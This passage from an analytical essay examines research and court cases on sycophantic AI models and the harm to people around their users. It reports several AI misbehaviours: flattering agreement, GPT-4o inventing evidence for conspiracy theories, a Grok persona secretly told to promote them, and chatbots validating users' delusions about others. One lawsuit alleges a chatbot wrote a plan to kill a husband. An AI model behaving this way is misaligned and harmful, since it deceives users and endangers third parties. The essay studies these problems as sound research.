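The simulated user starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and replies. Each piece has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply reports one piece at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations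 at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous.

Almost no conversations with an impartial chatbot ended in a spiral. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every reply, half did, because the user became certain of whatever she happened to say first. A chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply in ten still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

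Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first forbade the chatbot from saying anything false. This reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, since a chatbot can still mislead by mentioning a child's severe reaction to a flu shot and leaving out the study that found no link with autism. The second had the user suspect that the chatbot might be sycophantic and work out from its replies how sycophantic it was. This helped a great deal, and spirals stayed significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot only when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent they became rarer, because the user noticed that the chatbot always agreed and stopped believing it.

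Some spirals still occurred with both remedies in place. The truthful chatbot misled suspicious users more often than the lying one did, presumably because it is harder to notice that facts have been selected than that they have been made up.

A user who has switched on "Always on your side" resembles the suspicious user in the simulation with an extremely sycophantic chatbot, who learns very little but is seldom deluded. A user is in more danger when her assistant is mildly sycophantic and nobody has warned her, which fairly describes many defaults. If people reasoned like the simulated user, a developer would do better to label an extreme setting clearly than to remove it and leave a slightly sycophantic default in place.

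People don't reason like that. In the experiment on quarrels, a banner about sycophancy lowered trust slightly but didn't make people more willing to make up. Chandra and colleagues infer that if even an ideal reasoner can spiral, real people certainly can. That seems right for someone who talks only to a chatbot for weeks, but it is less convincing for everyone else, because the simulated user has no doctor, newspaper or sister to consult and believes whatever an apparently impartial chatbot tells her. Real users may also be safer than an ideal reasoner if they pay less attention to the chatbot's replies.

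### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

The clearest evidence on false beliefs comes from experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade people. Much of it is encouraging. For example, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* reports that chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories about health. *Just the Facts* (2026) questions how the original experiments of this kind measured success. Participants rated a summary of their belief that often included their reasons for it, so a lower rating might mean that they had given up one reason but still believed the conspiracy theory.

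Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked whether the same technique works in reverse. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The second used GPT-4o as OpenAI released it, and the safeguards made almost no difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9, depending on which side the chatbot argued. After GPT-4o made up some evidence, one participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

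That participant then had a second conversation, which corrected the false claims, and finished at 10 per cent. The direction of this change was typical, though not its size. In the first experiment, corrections left people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. Arguing for the truth also produced large shifts more often. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

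In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but it remained about as good at refuting them. The remaining effect is roughly what one would expect from Chandra and colleagues' simulation. GPT-4o still made some false claims, but a chatbot can also build a misleading case from true ones. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories.

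These results apply to some personality settings more than others. The participants hadn't asked anyone to persuade them, whereas an agreeable assistant supports a conspiracy theory only when its user brings one up. The closest match on the market is the Grok persona whose hidden instructions were to convince users of conspiracy theories. But people who pick such a persona may already believe these theories, which leaves less to change, or they may only want to be entertained.

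Warnings can partly protect people from a persuasive chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from showing people a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. But a warning can also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot that corrected misconceptions was less persuasive to people who had heard it was politically biased. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A label that appears only when an agreeable setting is switched on avoids this problem.

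### From the user's belief to somebody else's

A false belief about aircraft trails becomes a spillover only if it affects someone else, for example if the believer convinces his neighbours.

Costello and colleagues came closest to testing whether this happens when they had participants write mock social media posts about the theory they had discussed. Participants whose chatbot had argued against the theory wrote much more accurate posts. Those whose chatbot had argued for it believed it more, but their posts were hardly less accurate. Perhaps they were willing to entertain the theory privately but not to endorse it publicly.

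Nobody read those posts, so we don't know whether readers would have believed them. No published experiment appears to have followed a false belief from an assistant to its user and then to a third person. The best evidence so far is that chatbots can easily change what their users think, and that refuting false claims improves what users are ready to tell others, while promoting false claims does little to worsen it. This second finding is fairly good news for third parties, but it comes from a single set of mock posts.

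Such a test would not be difficult. Researchers could have each participant talk to an assistant about a topic and then discuss it with a partner who hadn't used one, and measure the partner's belief before and after the discussion.

### Whether users want more agreement

If people want agreement, competition will push every company to supply more of it, and limits on a few settings will do little good. The evidence seems contradictory. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over ones that challenged them, and Cheng and colleagues' participants also preferred the model that agreed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which chatbot was which, found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

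The choice of comparison explains most of this. Rathje and colleagues compared sycophancy with disagreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with an ordinary assistant that already agreed quite a lot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* made both comparisons in one study and found both results. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. They also rated the accuracy-first version lower for trust than the ordinary one, at 3.73 against 4.26. But they rated the ordinary version about as highly as either sycophantic version.

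Most people seem to like some agreement and to get as much as they want already. It makes the answers they receive less accurate, although they may not notice. In a separate test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with 82 per cent of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 60 per cent and the most sycophantic with 9 per cent. The accuracy-first version had instructions to stay respectful, but people may still have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement. The study varied the two together, so their effects can't be separated.

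*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a developer trains a model on people's preferences. In 2023, 1,500 people rated replies from various models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary small Llama model. The second had further training on everyone's combined ratings, and the third had training that also adapted it to each person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the person instead.

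People preferred both models with extra training to the ordinary model. On a 100-point scale, they rated the one trained on everybody's ratings 4.3 points higher and the individually adapted one 5.8 points higher. The model with the written description did worse than the ordinary one, largely because its replies were shorter.

The extra training also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, which suggests that sycophancy accounted for about one point of the trained models' advantage. By the same calculation, specific, detailed replies accounted for roughly twice as much. These estimates are rough because they rest on correlations, but they suggest that a company could avoid the added sycophancy and still keep most of the gain in ratings.

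The model adapted to each person led the one trained on pooled ratings by only 1.5 points, so most of what people rewarded was the same for everyone. Training on ratings can also make a model flatter people who never asked for it, as happened with the GPT-4o update, and a developer can't prevent that by removing a preset.

Companies don't yet seem to be competing to make their models flatter users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra line. Sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. Users who want the extreme version have to create it themselves, by adding a single sentence.

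### People who would choose the setting

All these experiments on the effects of agreement assigned people to an assistant. That is the right way to measure an assistant's effect on people in general, but a setting affects only those who select it. Suppose one person in ten would choose a very agreeable assistant, and it would make those people's opinions 10 points more extreme but have no effect on anyone else. If an experiment assigned the assistant at random, researchers would find an average effect of 1 point and probably report no effect. The relevant effect for judging the setting is the 10-point change among people who would choose it.

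An experiment on people who hadn't asked for agreement could also exaggerate the danger, because people who choose agreement may know what they are getting and discount it, as they do with a friend who always takes their side. But the people who most want reassurance may be those who have begun to have doubts and would rather not have them, like Clifford's shipowner.

Conlon and Schwardmann have some evidence on a related choice. They asked participants before each decision whether they would like to discuss that task with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later one. They acted on the answer for one participant in a hundred, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. People didn't ask for advice on the tasks where it polarised them. They wanted it more for tasks with a correct answer and less for moral ones. The views of those who used AI at least weekly converged more than the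 views of those who used it less. These results are reassuring about who uses assistants and what for, but they don't show who would add the extra line.

The same method would work for settings. Researchers could ask participants which personality they would pick, assign them one at random, and compare the effects on those who wanted an assistant that agreed with them and those who didn't. A project at MIT is moving in this direction. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment that separately varies how far an assistant bends its answer towards the user's belief and how soothingly it talks, to find out which combination suits which user. A nervous new employee, for instance, might benefit from more encouragement than an experienced manager would.

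People seem to value choosing an assistant's personality themselves. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of personalising an assistant. On average, participants gave 74 out of 100 to methods that rely on what people say they want or on their ratings of replies, and 53 to methods that infer what people want from things like chat history or psychological profiles. A developer that replaced its personality menu with an assistant that adapts to each user unasked would be moving to a kind of personalisation people find less acceptable, and the assistant might well agree with users just as much.

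## Violence, extremism and other recorded harms to third parties

Violence is too rare for an experiment with a few thousand volunteers to detect, and researchers could not ethically allow it to happen. Evidence on whether assistants contribute to violence therefore comes from records of ordinary conversations and from court cases.

### False beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic or the University of Toronto, had AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded those with no obvious risk, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for the risk that users would form false beliefs, rely on Claude for moral judgements or let it make personal decisions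 for them. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a person's.

The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

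The false beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, for example that a partner was "clearly a narcissist". Claude seldom made things up and more often confirmed what the user already suspected, having heard only the user's side. In one group of severe cases, it repeatedly agreed that relatives, colleagues or officials were secretly persecuting the user. In another, users relied on its verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive action against neighbours, relatives and business rivals.

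Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most still held the belief. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message never tell the assistant.

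These are the best figures available on how often an assistant misleads people about each other, but they don't measure how many third parties were harmed. The researchers saw only what users typed, so they couldn't check whether the partner really was a narcissist or what became of the supposed conspirator. They were studying harm to users and deliberately excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, such as an open plan to hurt a neighbour.

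They also did not compare personality settings. The closest they came was examining 4,150 conversations in which users seemed strongly attached to an AI. The great majority of these users were attached to the assistant itself, and only a small share to a character they had invented. This is another sign that the default personality affects more people than any setting does, though it may only mean that few people use Claude to invent characters.

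### What one in 1,300 means

Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, complains that people were citing the study as proof that one chatbot interaction in 1,500 ends in a psychotic break. The study doesn't show this, because its ratings describe what a conversation might lead to and aren't diagnoses. The "severe" level also covers replies that contain fabricated information, so a conversation could be rated severe without anyone having a delusion.

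Caulfield mainly objects that an assistant often has to take its user's word for things. He once told a tool he was building about a film scene that was playing on his television, and the model insisted that he was imagining it. He says he hadn't read the study closely. His examples count much more against the "moderate" level, which includes validating a questionable belief, than against the "severe" one.

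His point matters a good deal for third parties, though. A woman who tells an assistant that her husband frightens her may be deluded, but she may well be right, and an assistant that argued with her could leave her in danger. The assistant can't tell which from her account alone, but it has a much better chance of noticing if she starts planning to hurt him. This is a reason to make an assistant stop agreeing when a user plans to hurt someone, rather than whenever a user accuses someone.

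### Jaswant Singh Chail and his companion

In the best-documented criminal case, the user had created the AI character himself. On Christmas morning in 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, walked through the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences. The judge sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital, and explained at length his conclusions about Chail's state of mind (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

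Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, three weeks before the attempt and made a companion called Sarai. He told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. When he wondered about going after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. One of the psychiatrists who had treated him thought he would have been especially vulnerable to this encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but also thought the supportive program may have strengthened Chail's intentions.

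Chail's Replika companion can't have given him the idea of killing the Queen. The judge, Hilliard, found that Chail had conceived of it earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November, 23 days before he joined Replika. Hilliard accepted that by Christmas Chail had the delusion that he was talking to an angel through the app, but made no finding that the companion had caused the attempt.

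The companion may also have helped persuade Chail to give himself up. Two weeks before, it had told him that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to surrender, and Hilliard accepted that account. But Chail also told a psychiatrist that the hope of joining Sarai after death had been a big part of his motivation, and on Christmas Eve the companion had agreed that they would be united in death. His attachment to it seems to have both motivated him and helped to stop him. A colder companion might have encouraged him less, but it would also have given him less reason to stop.

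It is unclear how much of this personality Chail chose. He created the companion, but Hilliard's account includes no instruction from him that it should approve of violence. The companion was the first to suggest a romantic role play, a week after he joined, so some of what affected him came from the company's design. A rule against users writing violent characters would probably not have applied to Sarai.

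### The killing of Suzanne Adams

According to the police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, in the Connecticut house they shared. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that this was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Her estate says she had never used ChatGPT and did not know what it was telling her son.

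Soelberg had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT, so outsiders can check part of the estate's story. In the videos, ChatGPT told him he wasn't mentally ill and agreed that people were conspiring against him. Collins and colleagues also report that it affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him. The public conversations include no discussion of killing her. When it sued, the estate said OpenAI had refused to hand over the rest.

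The estate also alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to be sycophantic, told it not to challenge false premises and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and described its work on recognising distress, but didn't answer these claims in its first statement. The estate's complaint is about the standard product, not a personality that Soelberg had picked.

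Soelberg's estate has brought a separate case in federal court, arguing that neither death would have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the case because it covered the same issues as the state case, but he refused in April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he distinguished the question of whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions and violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death from the question of whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused her son's. He decided only that both cases could continue, and made no finding about what caused either death.

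The distinction Seeborg drew matters here because most of the suits against OpenAI seem to concern harm to its users. A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), on bringing such suits together in California, lists the Adams case beside that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user who took his own life. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an American legal campaign group, announced three more suits, over a 15-year-old's suicide and two adults' psychosis. If true, these allegations are terrible and may justify protecting users, but they don't show that the same design endangers anyone else.

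### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others on Florida State University's campus in Tallahassee. The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty, and Newsday reports that a judge set his trial for October 2026 after two postponements. A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), he said that an initial review of Ikner's chat logs showed him asking for advice about weapons and about when the campus would be busy. No court has tested the attorney general's account of this evidence.

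Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed in the FSU shooting, has sued OpenAI. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* quotes the company's reply that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss a widow's claim. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow responded in October that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

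How much personality mattered in this case depends on which side is right. If ChatGPT only supplied facts, a curt assistant would have supplied the same ones, and the remedy would be to recognise dangerous questions. If it encouraged the gunman, as the suit claims, its manner matters too. Either way, he probably did not choose the chatbot's personality, since OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities only after the shooting.

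Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports that a survivor of the FSU shooting filed her own federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. A month later, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing new models, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. That order would be far broader than any limit on personalities, and the allegations about one user's questions seem a weak basis for it.

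### Alleged plots against a husband and a former girlfriend

A lawsuit reported in November 2026 alleges two kinds of conduct that are hard to separate in the Florida case. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment. No court has ruled on these claims.

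If the allegations are true, the plan is the easier part to condemn. A preference for a supportive assistant doesn't cover a plan to kill someone, and even Scanlon's original principle didn't protect supplying the means. The alleged delusions are harder to judge for Caulfield's reason, since an assistant can't assume that a wife who describes an abusive husband is wrong. But it could have refused to help with the killing without forming an opinion about the marriage. The suit accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety, so the target is again the company's design and not a setting the woman had chosen.

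In a stalking case from April, a woman sued OpenAI anonymously in San Francisco, saying that her former boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would go back to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. She blames GPT-4o for validating his delusions, including a belief that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. The judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day it first heard of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months.

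The order shows a way to protect a named person without changing other users' assistants, like Mill's penalty for the violent drinker. It doesn't establish that ChatGPT made the man dangerous. Such an order works only when the person in danger knows about the danger, and Adams, according to her estate, did not know.

### Characters written to be extremists

Chail's companion became involved in his violent plan because he told it about the plan. Other users have written characters that are extremists from the start. Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, tried several on Character.AI and wrote about them in the *Daily Telegraph* in January 2024. One, presented as a senior leader of Islamic State, expressed devotion to the group and tried to recruit him. Character.AI's terms already prohibited extremist content.

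These characters are the clearest examples in this section of a chosen personality, because users open characters that strangers wrote to be extremist. Hall, however, was looking for them, knew what he was talking to and was not at risk of joining. His tests showed that such characters were available and would try to recruit people, but not whether they would persuade anyone.

In more recent experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, much as the exposed Grok persona was written to do. These experiments fill only a little of the gap. Believing that a secret cabal runs the world is very different from attacking someone, and a person who starts a conversation with an Islamic State leader persona is probably curious, hostile or partly convinced already.

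A human extremist recruiter has limited time and risks arrest with each approach, while an AI character can talk to any number of people at any hour. But a human recruiter can offer money, contacts and real comradeship, and can notice when a recruit is wavering and why. No court appears to have found that an extremist character led a user to attack anyone. It's still reasonable to worry about these characters, because a terrorist attack is severe enough that even a small probability of one matters, and society loses little if nobody can chat with a simulated Islamic State recruiter.

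### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a route to harm exists. In 2021, Chail confided in a chatbot while planning an assassination, and it reassured him. Soelberg's videos show an assistant agreeing with his delusions, reportedly including delusions about the woman he went on to kill.

We can't tell from individual cases how often an AI assistant leads someone to violence. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote. If, as an illustration, one in 100,000 of them killed somebody in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 8,000 killers, and many of them would have complained to ChatGPT about their victims beforehand. Lawyers could find damning-looking logs every week even if ChatGPT had never changed anyone's mind.

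The count is also too low in some respects. Victims may never learn that an assistant was involved, and a cruel message or a lost job seldom leads to a lawsuit against a technology company. If ChatGPT talks a furious man out of attacking his brother, no court will hear of it either. We know about Sarai's part in Chail's surrender only because he had already reached the castle.

The order of events in a chat log sometimes helps show whether a particular act would have happened anyway. The log is weak evidence against the assistant if a man accuses his mother of spying in his first message, but much stronger evidence if the assistant raises the idea and the man resists it, then accepts it over several weeks. That is why the Adams estate wants the complete history, and why the chat logs in the stalking case may matter more than the order that blocked the account. But even a complete log can't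 show what someone would have done with a different assistant, or with none.

A jury may still have to decide, on the balance of the evidence, whether ChatGPT contributed to a death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted early in 2026 that causation remained central to these cases and that courts had adopted no general theory of developers' duties. It also described a suit against Character.AI that settled before the court reached the merits. Other cases could easily settle too, leaving liability undecided.

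In all the American suits described here, the plaintiffs blame the product as the company designed it, so a verdict against OpenAI would mainly support changing the default. It would also have some bearing on the settings users choose. If GPT-4o's default manner was dangerous to people around a deluded user, a written instruction that restores that manner is probably dangerous to them too.

Developers could test whether an agreeable assistant makes users more likely to threaten others. A developer could take the users who ask for one, give a random half of them a version that stops agreeing when they describe a plan against a named person, and count how many in each half later report having threatened someone. Comparing users of the agreeable setting with everybody else could mislead, since angrier people may be more likely to choose it. To distinguish 26 users in 10,000 making threats from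 20 in 10,000, the trial would need about 100,000 people in each group. A trial that size is far beyond a university's budget but would involve only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Even so, it would miss any effect on killings, which are much rarer than threats.

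## Which personality choices a developer may refuse

Companies already refuse some personalities without waiting for a court or a legislature. Character.AI's terms, for example, prohibited extremist content before Jonathan Hall found extremist characters on its site. A company doesn't have to prove in public that a personality is dangerous before refusing it, and can reverse the decision within a day. But a wrong decision can affect hundreds of millions of people at once.

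### Law, developer and user

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, divide decisions about personalising a model among three parties. The law forbids a few things, such as adapting a model to incite genocide. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits, for reasons that may include ethics, strategy or profit, and users decide the rest.

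A developer may set stricter limits than the law, and a user may set stricter limits than the developer, but neither may loosen the limits above them. If the law bans incitement, OpenAI can't offer an inciting preset, and no user can unlock one with a written instruction. OpenAI may also decline to offer a sarcastic preset, even if the law allows sarcasm. A law mostly punishes people after they break it, while a developer can leave the forbidden setting out of its product.

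A bluntly critical personality is easy to allow. A user who wants harsh criticism of his essays is choosing a style, and Kirk and colleagues would leave style to users because it creates few risks for anyone else. If he has the AI criticize a coworker's essay and sends her the result, she may be hurt, but she would have the same complaint if he had written the criticism himself.

Developers may decide whether to let users choose a partisan assistant. Kirk and colleagues suggest that one company might allow far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist ones, but this doesn't settle how a company should decide. Harm to third parties is a poor reason to refuse, because the validating chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments made political opinions only slightly more extreme, and because people have a strong interest in making up their own minds about politics. A company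 may have other reasons to refuse, such as not wanting to appear partisan.

The always-agreeing confidant fits the scheme worst. The scheme gives control of each attribute of an assistant to either the user or the developer, but who should control agreeableness depends on the conversation. In most conversations, constant agreement puts nobody else at risk, so the user should control it. The developer should control it when, for example, a tenant consults his assistant from outside his landlord's door, because taking the tenant's side could then put the landlord at risk. The scheme would work better if it divided up conversations instead of attributes. The tenant could then decide how agreeable his assistant is until he describes a plan against somebody, when the developer's limit would apply.

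Kirk and colleagues think that letting users create a racist or extremist model risks serious harm to other people. The developer has a much better reason to refuse here than in the partisan case, because the possible harm is an attack. Some people do have a use for an extremist character. A teacher, for example, might want her pupils to practise resisting a recruiter. A developer could give her a scripted exercise that ends when the lesson does, and still refuse to offer a character that anyone can use alone at any time.

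### What the written rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users can't override the Spec's hard rules, which mostly forbid things like contributing to physical harm or breaking the law. Most of the other rules are defaults. Tone is a weak default that can change with the context. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing (OpenAI, 2025). Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that change only when the user explicitly asks.

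A user who picks a friendly preset or becomes upset when contradicted shouldn't get a less truthful assistant. But one who writes "agree with everything I say" might, because OpenAI treats avoiding sycophancy as a default rather than a hard rule.

This seems to conflict with another OpenAI commitment, made in 2025, that customising ChatGPT would never override anything firmer than its weakest defaults. A sentence in ChatGPT's instruction box is both a customisation and an explicit request, so it's unclear whether it can switch off truthfulness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest version of the Model Spec with its predecessor and found that OpenAI had kept both provisions. OpenAI should say which one governs the box, since that is the obvious place to ask ChatGPT to always agree with you.

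OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest version of the spec, dated 29 October 2026, which is reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its detailed rules about style, which should now follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz regrets that "love humanity" and "be curious" were dropped too, because he doesn't regard them as matters of style. Still, giving users more control over tone seems right, since it poses little risk to other people.

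Most of OpenAI's stated reasons for resisting sycophancy concern the user. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a research log, quotes the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, under which the assistant may politely push back when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". It also notes that the passage describes the model's intended behaviour and isn't a control that business customers can set. The Decoder quotes another passage from the same version, which asks for a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise".

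Mowshowitz quotes an example from the October revision about an angry email. The model may help the user reflect, because he might later regret sending it. This reasoning leaves out the recipient. If the user thinks it over and still wants to send the email, the decision is his. That is the right result under Mill's principle if the email is merely rude, and the hard rules would apply to a threat of violence. But elsewhere OpenAI does want models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

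OpenAI doesn't sort its rules by whom they protect, but its reasons suggest roughly this division.

| Rule | Can an adult user change it? | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| No help with violence | No | Other people |
| No exposing private information | No | Other people |
| Truthfulness and objectivity | By asking explicitly | The user, and others through the user |
| No sycophancy | By asking explicitly | The user, and others through the user |
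| No abuse | Yes, for example by asking for a "roast" | The user |
| Tone | Yes, even by implication | Hardly anyone |

This is close to what Mill would have wanted, because the rules that users can't change are mostly those that directly protect other people. The rules are weaker against harm that others suffer when a user acts on the assistant's answer. For example, a user can ask the assistant to agree with him, then act on that agreement against a flatmate who had no say. An August update might help her. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how the company's models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a user's claim, without evidence, that his flatmate has been stealing from him. The update also clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers, whom Mill's principle did not cover.

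Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. A model that relies on judgement may deal better with the tenant at his landlord's door, because Anthropic does not need to have anticipated his case. But users will find it harder to predict what the model will refuse and to show that a refusal was a mistake.

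xAI seems to draw its line much further out. Grok's conspiracy-theory persona was part of xAI's own product, not something a user had smuggled past the company. Character.AI had the opposite trouble, a strict rule that it failed to enforce.

Written rules don't guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave, and cites the GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. It says it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it has published tests in which newer models comply better than older ones. Those tests help anybody who wants to hold the company to its rules, but a third party would also want to know how the models behave after a user has asked them to agree.

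### Why a developer may say no

The simplest argument for a developer's authority is that nobody has a right to its work. A cartoonist may turn down a commission she finds cruel without proving that it would hurt anyone, and the client can still draw the cartoon himself. Likewise, OpenAI may decline to supply a character that jeers at its user's neighbours. The harm principle sets a demanding test for compelling people, and declining to sell them something isn't normally compulsion.

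A developer that is free to refuse a personality setting doesn't always have a duty to refuse it. It does have that duty when, for example, its own tests show that the setting encourages angry users. If it then sells the setting unchanged, it shares the blame for any harm that results.

Companies also have less admirable reasons for refusing personalities. OpenAI, for example, lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the aims of the Model Spec. A business is entitled to protect itself, but limits set for that reason may not protect third parties. A company worried about bad press might refuse a foul-mouthed comedian who would hurt nobody, yet allow a polite assistant that agrees with every accusation its user makes, which could hurt the people accused.

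The comparison with a cartoonist also gets weaker as the developer gets bigger. If a town has only one printer, an author whose pamphlet is turned down has no other shop to go to, so that printer's taste decides what the town can read. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls the concentration of power and knowledge in large technology companies "worrisome".

A small number of people can shape a standard assistant. In one early training project, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent. A developer that refused all customisation to stay neutral might therefore give everyone an assistant that reflects the tastes of a small group.

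OpenAI recognises part of this problem. It trains its models to follow ranked instructions rather than their own view of what is good for society, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its example of a user who asks for a tobacco company's business plan, the assistant should write the plan without demanding a justification. Tobacco harms far more people than sarcasm does, so a company that accepts this request has little basis for refusing users a cynical assistant for the good of society.

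But people at OpenAI wrote the ranking. Any employee can propose a change, and dozens have contributed text, while outsiders can only send comments. How much this matters depends on what the company refuses. If it let assistants argue for one party's tax policy but not the other's, it would bias a debate that the public should settle. Refusing to supply an assistant that recruits for Islamic State biases no debate worth protecting. The more people a developer's assistants advise, and the more a refusal depends on disputed opinions, the better the developer's reasons need to be.

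### Whether rivals change the argument

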